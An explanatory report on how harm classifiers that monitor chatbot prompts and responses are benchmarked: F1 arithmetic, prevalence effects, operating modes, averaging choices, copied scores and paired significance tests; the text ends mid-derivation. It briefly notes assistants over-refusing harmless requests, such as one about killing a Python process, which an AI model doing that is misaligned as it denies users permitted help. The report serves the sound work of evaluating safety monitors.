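# What small accuracy gains on harm-classification leaderboards reveal

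## Harm classifiers, their test sets and the size of one point

A harm classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as harmful or not harmful. A chatbot's operator runs it alongside the chatbot's language model to check what the user typed or what the chatbot is about to send back, and blocks or flags whatever it marks as harmful. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as external monitors that supplement the chatbot's own safety training. An operator can add one without retraining the chatbot.

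Developers compare these classifiers on roughly ten public test sets, and a new one usually scores one to three points higher than its predecessors. For example, *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores between 0.96 and 1.76 points above those of GuardReasoner, the older classifier used as the starting point for its training. Whether a lead of that size means a better classifier depends first on what the score counts and how many test examples make up one point.

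### Prompt harm, response harm and refusal

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early model of this kind, which Meta built by fine-tuning a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's input has four parts: a safety policy (the written rules for what counts as harmful, here a numbered list of categories), an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the numbers of the violated categories.

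The instruction about whose messages to assess matters because a prompt and its response often have different labels. If a user asks for help with a burglary and the assistant refuses, the prompt is harmful but the response is harmless. Inan and colleagues argued that users mostly ask for information while assistants mostly supply it, and that the moderation tools of the time did not account for this difference. Since then, prompt harm and response harm have been separate tasks with separate scores.

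*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added refusal detection, which identifies whether the assistant declined to answer. In its example, a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). The response is harmless whether the assistant explains the command or mistakes the question for one about violence and declines, so you can't tell from a response-harm label that an assistant is over-cautious. The annotators counted a reply as a refusal if it declined only part of the request or steered the user elsewhere. If a reply opened with a refusal but then gave the answer, they counted it as compliance.

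### From four counts to one score

All three tasks are yes-or-no decisions, so every test example is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives enough detail to work out all four counts for a real classifier. On a set of 446 responses, 78 of them harmful, the model raised about 20 false alarms and missed 5 harmful responses. It therefore correctly flagged 73 harmful responses and correctly passed about 348 harmless ones.

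| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 73 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 78 |
| Harmless | 20 false positives (FP) | 348 true negatives (TN) | 368 |
| Total | 93 | 353 | 446 |

The usual measures follow from these counts (own calculation):

- Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is (73 + 348) / 446, or 94.4%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, is 73 / 93, or 78.5%.
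- Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, is 73 / 78, or 93.6%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the harmful class, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Here that is 146 / 171, or 85.4%.

Papers on harm classifiers nearly always report F1, multiplied by 100, and a "point" is one unit on that scale. Accuracy is a poor measure when most responses are harmless. A classifier that never flags anything would be 82.5% accurate on these 446 responses, but its F1 would be zero, because the F1 formula leaves out true negatives. On another set of 1,689 responses, the same HaloGuard model made about 69 false alarms and 85 misses, which gives it an accuracy of 91% but an F1 of only 71.9.

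Prevalence, the share of examples that are harmful, affects F1 even when the classifier stays the same. If harmful items become rarer while the error rates stay constant, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags, so precision drops, which matters a great deal in real traffic.

F1 also depends on the operating point, the threshold or mode that determines how readily a classifier flags content. Lenin and colleagues compute a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word). Their system flags the response once a single token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Lower thresholds would catch more harm but raise more false alarms. Other classifiers have named modes. Liu, Li and colleagues scored one of them, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its strict and loose modes. Switching from strict to loose raised its F1 on prompts from 76.5 to 83.7 and lowered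 its F1 on responses from 81.3 to 79.1. Both changes occurred without retraining and are larger than many of the gains that developers announce for new models.

### The common English test sets

The counts below come from Rao and colleagues, whose selection later papers largely reuse, except for the count of WildGuardTest responses, which comes from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the F1 of a classifier that flags every item, which is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence (own calculation).

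| Test set | Origin of the text | Items | Harmful | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | | |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic requests, some plain and some disguised as jailbreaks | 1,725 (1,699 with a label) | 754 (44%) | 61.5 |
| ToxicChat | Real users of an online chatbot demo | 2,853 | 362 (13%) | 22.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Texts labelled under eight OpenAI risk categories | 1,680 | 522 (31%) | 47.4 |
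| AegisSafetyTest | Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data | 359 | 233 (65%) | 78.7 |
| HarmBench prompts | Requests meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 239 | 239 (100%) | 100 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Hand-written dangerous requests | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 |
| **Responses** | | | | |
| WildGuardTest | Answers from a range of language models | 1,725 | 285 (17%) | 28.4 |
| HarmBench responses | Answers to plain and jailbreak prompts | 602 | 273 (45%) | 62.4 |
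| XSTest responses | Answers to prompts that often only sound dangerous | 446 | 78 (17%) | 29.8 |
| BeaverTails | Answers from the model Alpaca-7B | 3,021 | 1,733 (57%) | 72.9 |
| SafeRLHF | Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 66.7 |

The BeaverTails and SafeRLHF figures are for subsamples that Rao and colleagues drew to reduce computation. Other groups draw different ones. Lenin and colleagues, for example, score 5,978 SafeRLHF responses. The main text of the WildGuard paper swaps the class counts for XSTest (368 harmful, 78 benign), but its appendix has them right. WildGuardTest has 26 prompts on which the annotators did not agree on a label. Liu, Huang and colleagues list 971 harmless prompts, 26 more than the 945 in the labelled data, so they seem to have counted the unlabelled prompts as harmless.

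ToxicChat is the only set in the table made up entirely of real user traffic, and even there the prevalence is not that of the traffic. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, found that about 7% of their whole collection was toxic. They then scored classifiers only on the part that humans had annotated, leaving out prompts that an automatic filter had rated as very probably harmless. That pushes the share of harmful items up. (The dataset also exists in two versions.)

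The last column gives a useful baseline for reading any leaderboard. On AegisSafetyTest, blind flagging scores 78.7, higher than the 74.1 that Rao and colleagues measured for the original Llama Guard and the 71.8 they measured for its successor. Their own classifier, WildGuard, scored 64.2 on SafeRLHF, where blind flagging scores 66.7. These classifiers still distinguish many harmful items from harmless ones, which blind flagging cannot do. But when at least half the items are harmful, F1 penalizes misses much more than false alarms, so a classifier that flags cautiously can score lower than one that flags everything.

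### Sets with only harmful items

SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompt set contain only harmful prompts, so false positives cannot occur and precision is always 100%. F1 then depends on recall alone, so a classifier that flags every prompt gets a perfect score.

With so few items, the number of prompts caught can be calculated from the score. A classifier that catches 99 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests has an F1 of 198 / 199, or 99.5. Rao and colleagues report 99.5 for WildGuard and 100 for GPT-4, a difference of one prompt. Llama Guard's 93.0 on the same set corresponds to 13 misses. OpenAI's moderation service has an F1 of 63.0 but caught only 46 prompts and missed 54 (own calculations).

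Recent classifiers have little room left to improve on SimpleSafetyTests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller and larger versions of its prompt classifier both score 100 on that set. On ToxicChat, the weakest set for both, they score 83.5 and 84.5 respectively. A perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests shows that a classifier doesn't miss blatant requests about suicide or child abuse, but it gives no information about false alarms.

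These sets still count as much as any other in the averages. The headline prompt score in the WildGuard paper is an unweighted mean over five sets, two of which contain only harmful items. A classifier that flags everything would average 69.7 (own calculation). Llama Guard averaged 74.4, and OpenAI's moderation service averaged 41.8.

### How many items make a point

On test sets with both classes, the conversion takes one more step because F1 depends on the mix of false alarms and misses. The simplest assumption is that a classifier makes equal numbers of each, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal.

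ToxicChat has 362 harmful prompts. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.80, and so an F1 of 80, catches 0.80 × 362 = 289.6 of them, misses 72.4 and raises 72.4 false alarms. (Fractional counts are fine in an estimate.) The formula gives 579.2 / 724 = 0.80. If a rival has the same recall but an F1 of 81, its denominator must be 579.2 / 0.81 = 715.1, which is 8.9 less, so the one-point gain amounts to about nine fewer false alarms.

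Catching a missed prompt raises F1 more than removing a false alarm, because it turns a false negative into a true positive. That adds two to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom, so about six such corrections are enough for the same point. Let D be 2TP + FP + FN and G be the higher F1 as a fraction. Gaining one point then requires removing 0.01 × D / G false alarms or catching 0.01 × D / (2 − G) misses. When false alarms and misses are equal in number, D is twice the number of harmful items, so the number of corrections in a point depends on how many harmful items the set has, not on its total size.

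The WildGuardTest prompts include 754 harmful items, so D is 1,508 if false alarms and misses are equal in number. From a starting F1 of 89, gaining one point takes about 17 fewer false alarms (15.08 / 0.90) or about 14 fewer misses (15.08 / 1.10). The table applies this report's own calculation to other sets, with the same assumption. The starting scores are WildGuard's published results, rounded, except on ToxicChat, where recent classifiers score higher than WildGuard's 70.8.

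| Test set | Starting F1 | False alarms per point | Misses per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 80 | 9 | 6 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 89 | 17 | 14 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72 | 14 | 8 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 89 | 5 | 4 |
| WildGuardTest responses | 75 | 7 or 8 | 5 |
| HarmBench responses | 86 | 6 | 5 |
| XSTest responses | 95 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| BeaverTails | 84 | 41 | 30 |

Classifiers rarely produce equal numbers of false alarms and misses, but the estimates hold up reasonably well. HaloGuard 2.0 had 20 false alarms and 5 misses on XSTest responses, and at those counts one point comes to two false alarms. The figures are also net, so two classifiers nine prompts apart on ToxicChat may give different answers on many more than nine, with most of the differences cancelling out.

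When scores are averaged over several sets, even fewer responses can decide the ranking. Lenin and colleagues report a mean F1 of 83.63 for HaloGuard over six response sets, against 83.57 for two versions of Qwen3Guard. Each set counts for a sixth of that mean, whatever its size. One more false alarm among the 446 XSTest responses would have lowered HaloGuard's F1 there from 85.4 to 84.9 and its mean by 0.08, more than its lead of 0.06 (own calculation). Lenin and colleagues themselves call the margin small and instead stress that their model has a fifth to a tenth of the parameters.

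*ConsisGuard* (2026) and RealGuard instead weight each set by its number of items. With the sizes Liu, Li and colleagues list, XSTest then makes up about 6% of the response average and BeaverTails 39%. A single XSTest item loses most of its influence, and the average depends heavily on how well a classifier fits the BeaverTails labels.

A one-point lead on a single test set can therefore rest on anything from one or two items to about forty, and a better classifier is only one possible cause. The scoring may have differed, for example in operating point, subsample or averaging method. One classifier may have done better by chance on the particular examples in the test set. Some labels may be wrong, and others may be disputed, because reasonable annotators disagree about what counts as harmful or because the test set and the classifier follow different safety policies. One classifier's training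 data may overlap with the test set. Several of these causes can act at once, and a reader has to check each of them before crediting the gain to the classifier.

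## Checking that two scores measure the same thing

Before doing any statistics, a reader has to know whether two F1 scores are comparable. Both evaluations must use the same test items, operating point and averaging rule, and handle prompt templates and policy text the same way. It also matters whether the developers of a new classifier ran the older one themselves or copied its score from an earlier paper. A mismatch in any of these can move a score by more than the one to three points that a new classifier usually gains.

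### The same test items

Two scores can be reported under the same benchmark name but come from different items, as ToxicChat shows. Lin and colleagues split their 10,166 prompts at random into training and test halves of 5,083 each. Each half includes prompts that humans never labelled, because an automatic filter had already rated them harmless. On a trial sample, the filter missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts.

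Most papers use only the 2,853 human-labelled test prompts, 13% of which are toxic. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, used all 5,083 in its 2026 comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, and about 7% of those are toxic. The larger version therefore has essentially the same toxic prompts plus 2,230 that count as harmless.

XSTest has a similar problem. Artificial Analysis uses XSTest's 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe, whereas the XSTest column in most papers refers to the set of 446 responses, so the two scores measure different things under the same name.

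Adding harmless prompts can only lower a classifier's F1, because they create no new true positives and every one that the classifier flags is a false alarm. More generally, let r be recall, f the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and p the prevalence. Dividing all the counts in the F1 formula by the number of harmful items gives

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × (1 − p) / p).

The last term contains the ratio of harmless to harmful items. If that ratio doubles, so does the weight of false alarms, even if the classifier behaves as before. A classifier that catches 80% of toxic prompts and flags 2.9% of harmless ones has an F1 of 80.0 on the 2,853-prompt version of ToxicChat and 73.4 on the full version, and would have an F1 of 87.5 on a set that was half toxic (own calculation, with r and f held constant).

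The real drop on ToxicChat is probably much smaller than 6.6 points, because a decent classifier should rarely flag the prompts that the filter had passed. Lin and colleagues expected that leaving them out would make little or no difference to how a model is assessed. But only about nine extra false alarms among those 2,230 prompts would produce a gap of one point.

One remedy is to compute F1 at an agreed prevalence. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) introduced a calibrated F1, also used in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), that replaces the test set's actual prevalence with a fixed reference value, so the set's mix of classes doesn't affect the score. Readers can calculate it by hand from a classifier's recall and false-alarm rate. It corrects only for class proportions, though, and can't adjust for harmless items that are easier in one set than in another. Averaging F1 over the harmful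 and harmless classes still leaves the score dependent on prevalence because, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out, each class's F1 depends on how common the other class is.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests classifiers on 79,331 prompts. Most of these carry a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and are labelled unsafe if the score exceeds a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the unsafe share from 90.6% to 24.5% while the classifiers' answers stay the same. The F1 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard falls from 81.9 to 49.4, although its recall rises from 71.2% to 92.3%. The F1 ranking of the five classifiers in that analysis reverses completely, with Qwen3Guard going from first to last. The higher cut-off affects F1 both by lowering the share of unsafe prompts and by changing what "unsafe"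 means.

### The same template and policy text

A classifier built on a language model receives instructions with each item, and their wording affects its answers. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran five classifiers with seven prompt templates each and found that accuracy varied across templates by 1.0 to 20.7 points, depending on the classifier.

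It is better to run each classifier the way its developers document, because using one template for all of them would be unfair to classifiers trained on a different one. Artificial Analysis did this and published its prompts. It gave Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard each test prompt through their own chat formats, with nothing added. For WildGuard and some of NVIDIA's models, it used the template from the developers' documentation.

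That rule doesn't cover classifiers that expect the user to supply the safety policy. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, Artificial Analysis had to write the policy itself. It wrote a single broad policy for each type of model and used it unchanged on all three test sets, so these classifiers' scores depend partly on what the tester wrote. For example, the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard classes a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as safe, while Qwen3Guard's built-in policy covers sexual imagery and descriptions in general. If the two models disagree about a prompt like that, each may be following its own policy correctly.

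The same comparison includes two general-purpose models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, run with a short classification prompt that Artificial Analysis wrote. Artificial Analysis labels those results exploratory, and they may not show the best these models can do. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and has several models in the comparison. Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent, and the published prompts at least let others repeat the runs.

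### The same operating point

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports a lead that depends on the operating point. On English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 over seven test sets, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier with 7 billion parameters.

Qwen3Guard gives one of three verdicts: safe, unsafe or controversial. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Qwen3Guard's developers, Alibaba's Qwen Team, computed its average of 90.0 using the higher-scoring mode on each test set. PolyGuard has only one score per set. The sums and the averages for the fixed modes below are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

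| Test set | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | Better of the two | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench prompts | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
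| **Sum** | 603.6 | 604.1 | 630.0 | 609.0 |
| **Sum / 7** | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

With the same mode used on every set, the three-point lead becomes a deficit of 0.7 or 0.8 points, depending on the mode. The smaller versions of Qwen3Guard also score lower when the mode is fixed. The 4-billion-parameter model averages 89.3 with the better mode on each set, but 85.6 in strict mode and 86.2 in loose mode. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures are 88.1, 84.7 and 84.6.

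The Qwen Team explains its selection rule in a note under the table and underlines the chosen scores. It offers two modes because safety policies differ between applications and between test sets, so no single yes-or-no boundary suits them all. It considers strict mode better matched to AegisSafetyTest and loose mode to OpenAI Moderation, whose guidelines are more permissive. A later section explains why test sets favour different modes.

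That is a sensible reason to build a classifier with two modes, and an operator who knows their own policy can benefit from the choice. It is a weaker basis for a comparison, because the team picked each mode after seeing which scored higher on the test labels, and PolyGuard had no such choice. Picking the better of two scores on each test set raises the average even if neither classifier has improved. For example, taking the better of PolyGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard on each set would give an average of 88.6, although the two average only 87.0 and 82.9 on their own (own calculation). A fair test could fix the mode from each test set's written guidelines before scoring, or choose it on separate validation data, and give rivals the same freedom to adjust their thresholds.

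In an experiment in the same report, the Qwen Team trained the 4-billion-parameter model with and without the third label, "controversial". Without it, the model averages 85.8 on the seven prompt sets. With it, the model averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode on each set (own calculation). The third label didn't raise the average score in either mode, so the whole 3.6-point gain came from choosing the better mode for each set.

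Qwen3Guard's lead on responses is much more robust. The 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.6 in strict mode, 82.4 in loose mode, and 83.9 when the better mode is chosen for each response set. The strongest rival, WildGuard, averages 79.9. One of the seven response sets is the Qwen Team's own, but strict mode still leads by 2.2 points without it (own calculation).

In an outside test, too, Qwen3Guard's results depended heavily on the mode. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 75.6 and the highest recall of 14 classifiers. Counting it as safe would reduce the F1 to 61.3 and put the model tenth on recall. On ToxicChat, by contrast, the same model scores 13.3 points higher in loose mode, which counts "controversial" as safe. A Qwen3Guard score therefore means little unless the mode is reported with it. Artificial Analysis says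 in its methodology section that it converts every answer to safe or unsafe, but does not specify how it classifies "controversial".

Developers can also choose an operating point without calling it a mode. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) present a small classifier in *GLiGuard*. It has separate outputs for overall safety, type of harm and jailbreak technique. They tried four rules for combining these outputs on the prompt test sets and adopted the one with the highest average, 87.7, compared with 87.0 for the safety output alone. This rule flags a prompt if either the safety output or the harm output does, which raises the score by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests but lowers it by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation. Because they chose the rule using the same test sets they scored it on, the 0.7-point gain is likely to be somewhat optimistic.

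*Exstill* (2026) reruns every classifier on the same items, each in its own prompt format, but still reports F1 "in best mode". Its own classifier trails the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 0.2 to 1.0 points on all four of the paper's averages, which is close enough that selecting the best mode could change the order. Llama Guard 4, which has no third verdict, trails by 13 to 15 points in English. Selecting the best mode can't explain a gap that large, because it added only 3.1 to 3.7 points to the same Qwen3Guard model's prompt average in the Qwen Team's results.

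### The same averaging rule

Even if the scores on every test set are identical, the overall average depends on how much each set counts. The Qwen Team counts all seven sets equally, so the two modes of the 8-billion-parameter model practically tie at 86.2 and 86.3. Liu and colleagues, the developers of RealGuard, reran the model on all of those sets except Aegis 2.0 and weighted each by its number of items. The table combines their scores with their set sizes. The shares and equal-weight averages are this report's own calculations.

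| Test set | Items | Share of the weighted average | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 41% | 68.5 | 82.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 25% | 89.7 | 86.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 24% | 68.4 | 81.2 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 359 | 5% | 91.6 | 76.2 |
| HarmBench prompts | 239 | 3% | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 1% | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| **Average, sets count equally** | | | 86.3 | 87.1 |
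| **Average, weighted by items** | | | 76.5 | 83.7 |

Weighting the average by number of prompts, instead of counting each dataset equally, increases the difference between loose and strict mode from 0.8 to 7.2 points. Loose mode does much better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which make up 65% of the weighted average but only a third of the equal-weight one. Strict mode's big advantage on AegisSafetyTest has little effect on the weighted average because that set has only 359 prompts.

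Whether Qwen3Guard beats PolyGuard also depends on the weights. Liu and colleagues did not run PolyGuard, but applying their weights to the Qwen Team's published scores on the same six sets gives it an average of 78.6, 2.1 points ahead of strict mode and 4.9 points behind loose mode (own calculation, assuming that the Qwen Team used the same items). With equal weights, PolyGuard leads both modes. So a reader has to decide how much real chatbot traffic should count relative to hand-written dangerous requests before judging which classifier is better on prompts.

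Weighting test sets by their number of items and weighting them equally both have advantages. Weighting by items gives less influence to small sets, whose scores are noisier. But a set's size mostly reflects its makers' labeling budget, which has little to do with the set's importance. Artificial Analysis chose equal weights so that ToxicChat, which would have had 70% of the weight under item weighting, would not dominate the average. Harsh and colleagues instead compute a single F1 over all their prompts together. RealToxicityPrompts contributes 85% of those prompts and all of the safe ones, so the F1 mostly describes performance on that source.

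The term "macro F1" can mean an average over test sets or an average over the harmful and harmless classes. *PL-Guard* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Polish, uses the class average. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" gets a class average of 43.8 on this test. Its F1 on the harmless class is zero, so its F1 on the harmful class must be twice the average, or 87.6 (own calculation). The same answers would therefore look much better in a paper that reports only F1 on the harmful class.

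Zaratiana and colleagues also describe their scores as macro-averaged F1. They report 97.7 for their classifier on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts. An F1 averaged over both classes could not exceed 50 there unless the classifier flagged everything, so at least that score must be the usual F1 on the harmful class. When a paper's wording is unclear, scores on all-harmful test sets are a quick way to check which F1 was used.

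### Copied scores and reruns

Developers often save effort by copying their rivals' scores from earlier reports. In the GLiGuard paper, all 54 scores for the six older classifiers match those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to the decimal place, which strongly suggests that Zaratiana and colleagues copied them. For Qwen3Guard, they used only the strict-mode scores and didn't name the mode. With those scores, Qwen3Guard averages 88.7 on their five prompt sets, behind PolyGuard's 89.4. Selecting the better mode on each set, as the Qwen Team did, would have raised Qwen3Guard's average to 91.2 and put it first (own calculation). GLiGuard would then trail the best rival by 3.5 points instead of the 1.7 reported in the paper.

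Copying scores also hides differences in the test items. GLiGuard scores 84.5 on SafeRLHF, where its rivals' copied scores range from 42.5 to 70.5. On XSTest it scores 74.3, against a copied 92.1 for Qwen3Guard. These gaps may reflect real differences between the models, but different groups draw different subsamples of SafeRLHF, and a copied score gives no way to check whether the items match. GLiGuard's 14-point lead over its best rival on SafeRLHF is a good reason to question whether they do.

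The Qwen Team seems to have copied some scores as well. Its row for WildGuard matches the results WildGuard's developers published, including 70.8 on ToxicChat and 64.2 on SafeRLHF, and its refusal-detection table gives an F1 for WildGuard but no precision or recall. On WildGuardTest prompts, WildGuard's apparently copied score ties with the new score for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode, at 88.9. When Liu and colleagues ran both models, Qwen3Guard scored 89.7 and WildGuard 88.0, a gap of 1.7 points, which is as large as many published gains.

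Most of the reruns agree well with the original figures. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, Liu and colleagues' results on the five prompt sets other than WildGuardTest are within 0.4 points of the Qwen Team's in both modes. Scores on WildGuardTest are less stable, possibly because 26 of its prompts have no agreed label. If a classifier with an F1 of 90 flags all 26, counting them as harmless instead of dropping them would lower its F1 by about 1.5 points (own calculation, assuming equal numbers of false alarms and misses beforehand).

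The largest discrepancy on WildGuardTest is for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which scores 85.6 in the Qwen Team's main table and 89.2 in the rerun. Much of this gap may be due to a misprint, because another table in the same report lists 88.4 for the same model, mode and test set. If 88.4 is correct, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points, in line with the rerun's increases of 0.8 to 1.3 points for the other Qwen3Guard sizes and modes. The published average of 89.3, which was calculated with the lower score, would then be 89.7. Anyone who copied the 85.6 or the average would have repeated the error, and comparing a new classifier with the 85.6 would have overstated its advantage over Qwen3Guard on WildGuardTest by almost three points.

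Reruns can go wrong too, for example if the tester uses an unsuitable template or misreads the answer format, and developers have little incentive to look for mistakes that make a rival look worse. It therefore helps to print the published score next to the rerun score and explain any difference of more than a few tenths of a point. Rerunning the older classifier also provides both classifiers' answers to every item, which published averages don't include. The most sensitive tests of whether a small gain could be due to chance require these item-by-item answers.

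## Testing whether a gain exceeds sampling chance

The 1,725 prompts in WildGuardTest are a sample of all the prompts its makers could have produced in the same way, and a different 1,725 would have given every classifier a slightly different score. So even when two scores are fully comparable, part of the gap between them depends on which prompts happened to be in the set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test score as an estimate of the score on the much larger, unseen pool of possible test items. Miller also notes that developers of language models usually print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead is statistically significant.

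### The standard error of one score

Accuracy is the easiest score to start with. Suppose a classifier would get a share p of the whole pool right. An item drawn at random then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

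SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 90% accuracy on 1,725 items, the standard error is 0.72 points, so the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.4 points (1.96 standard errors). At the same accuracy on the 359 items of AegisSafetyTest, the interval is plus or minus 3.1 points (own calculations).

The formula agrees well with intervals that developers have obtained by other means. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested classifiers that check a computer-using AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. It estimated intervals by resampling 324 labelled actions. For a classifier with 63.3% accuracy, it reports an interval of plus or minus 5.2 points, and the formula gives the same result.

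Leaderboards usually score all classifiers on the same items, which allows a much more sensitive test than scoring them on separate samples. If two classifiers with accuracies near 90% were scored on separate samples of 1,725 items each, their variances would add. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point, and a lead would have to exceed 2.0 points to be significant.

### Why only discordant items count

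Only discordant items, on which the two classifiers give different answers, can make their scores differ. An item that both get right or both get wrong affects the two scores equally. Since the answers are yes or no, exactly one classifier is right on each discordant item.

Let b be the number of items that only the new classifier gets right, and c the number that only the older one gets right. The gain in accuracy is (b − c) / n. If the two classifiers are equally good, each discordant item is like a coin toss, so b has an expected value of (b + c) / 2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c) / 2. Dividing the distance between b and its expected value by that standard deviation gives the statistic for McNemar's test:

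z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, which means two equally good classifiers would produce a gap this large less than one time in 20.

The counts below are invented, for a test set the size of WildGuardTest.

| | Older classifier right | Older classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier right | 1,490 | 78 | 1,568 |
| New classifier wrong | 60 | 97 | 157 |
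| Total | 1,550 | 175 | 1,725 |

The new classifier has an accuracy of 90.9% and the older one 89.9%, a lead of 18 items or 1.04 points. The two classifiers differ in correctness on 138 items (the discordant items), so z = 18 / √138 = 1.53. An exact test that treats each discordant item as a fair coin toss gives a p-value of 0.15, meaning that two equally good classifiers would differ by at least this much about one time in seven.

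If the accuracies stay the same but the classifiers disagree on only 38 items, with the new one right on 28 and the older one on 10, the lead is still 18 items. But z = 18 / √38 = 2.92, and the exact p-value falls to 0.005. A reader who saw only the two accuracies could not tell these cases apart. In both cases, the separate 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 89.5 to 92.3 for the new classifier and 88.4 to 91.3 for the older one.

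Overlapping error bars therefore do not rule out a small gain. Many new classifiers start from an older one or learn from similar data, so the two disagree on few items, and a paired test, which compares their answers to the same items, can detect a small difference. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared small jailbreak detectors on 5,924 prompts. Two of them disagreed on only 148, with one right on 94 and the other on 54. That split gives a p-value of 0.0013 for a gain of 0.64 F1 points. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also confirmed a lead of 1.49 points with a paired test, although the separate intervals overlapped.

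McNemar's test treats every mistake alike, which can hide a large difference in behaviour. On a set of 3,296 prompts, 97% of them harmful, Majhi and colleagues found no significant difference between their model Mamba and Meta's PromptGuard. Mamba alone was right on 59 prompts and PromptGuard alone on 81 (p = 0.076). But PromptGuard flagged all 100 harmless prompts, while Mamba correctly passed 58 of them. It helps to count the discordant items, those that only one model got right, separately for harmful and harmless examples before interpreting the total.

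### A paired bootstrap for F1

McNemar's test applies to accuracy, not to F1. F1 is a ratio of counts over the whole test set, not an average of item scores, so the standard-error formula above doesn't apply to it. Miller considers bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the test items) unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated measures, and F1 is one of those. A paired bootstrap works as follows:

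1. Make a table with one row per test item, containing the label, the new classifier's answer and the older classifier's answer.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute both F1 scores on the rows drawn, and subtract the older classifier's score from the new one's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and store each difference.
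5. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval for the gain.

If the interval excludes zero, the gain is larger than sampling chance would readily explain. Step 2 must draw whole rows because resampling each classifier's answers separately would discard the pairing and make the interval too wide.

Suppose that 754 items in the first invented table are harmful, and that each classifier's mistakes and the discordant items are split about equally between harmful and harmless examples. The F1 scores are then 89.6 and 88.4. The interval for the 1.2-point gain is about −0.3 to 2.7 (this report's approximation, from a formula rather than resampling). It includes zero, which agrees with McNemar's test.

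The same procedure works for an average over several test sets. The analyst resamples the items within each set, recomputes each set's score, and then averages the scores using the weights from the published comparison. He and colleagues did this for their average over nine benchmarks.

### How small a gain a test set can reveal

A significance test can miss a real gain if the test set is too small. The test's power is the probability that it detects a gain of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

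Let r be the discordant share, (b + c) / n. For a small gain, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(r / n). The observed gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. It varies around the true gain, and in 80% of samples it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true gain must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

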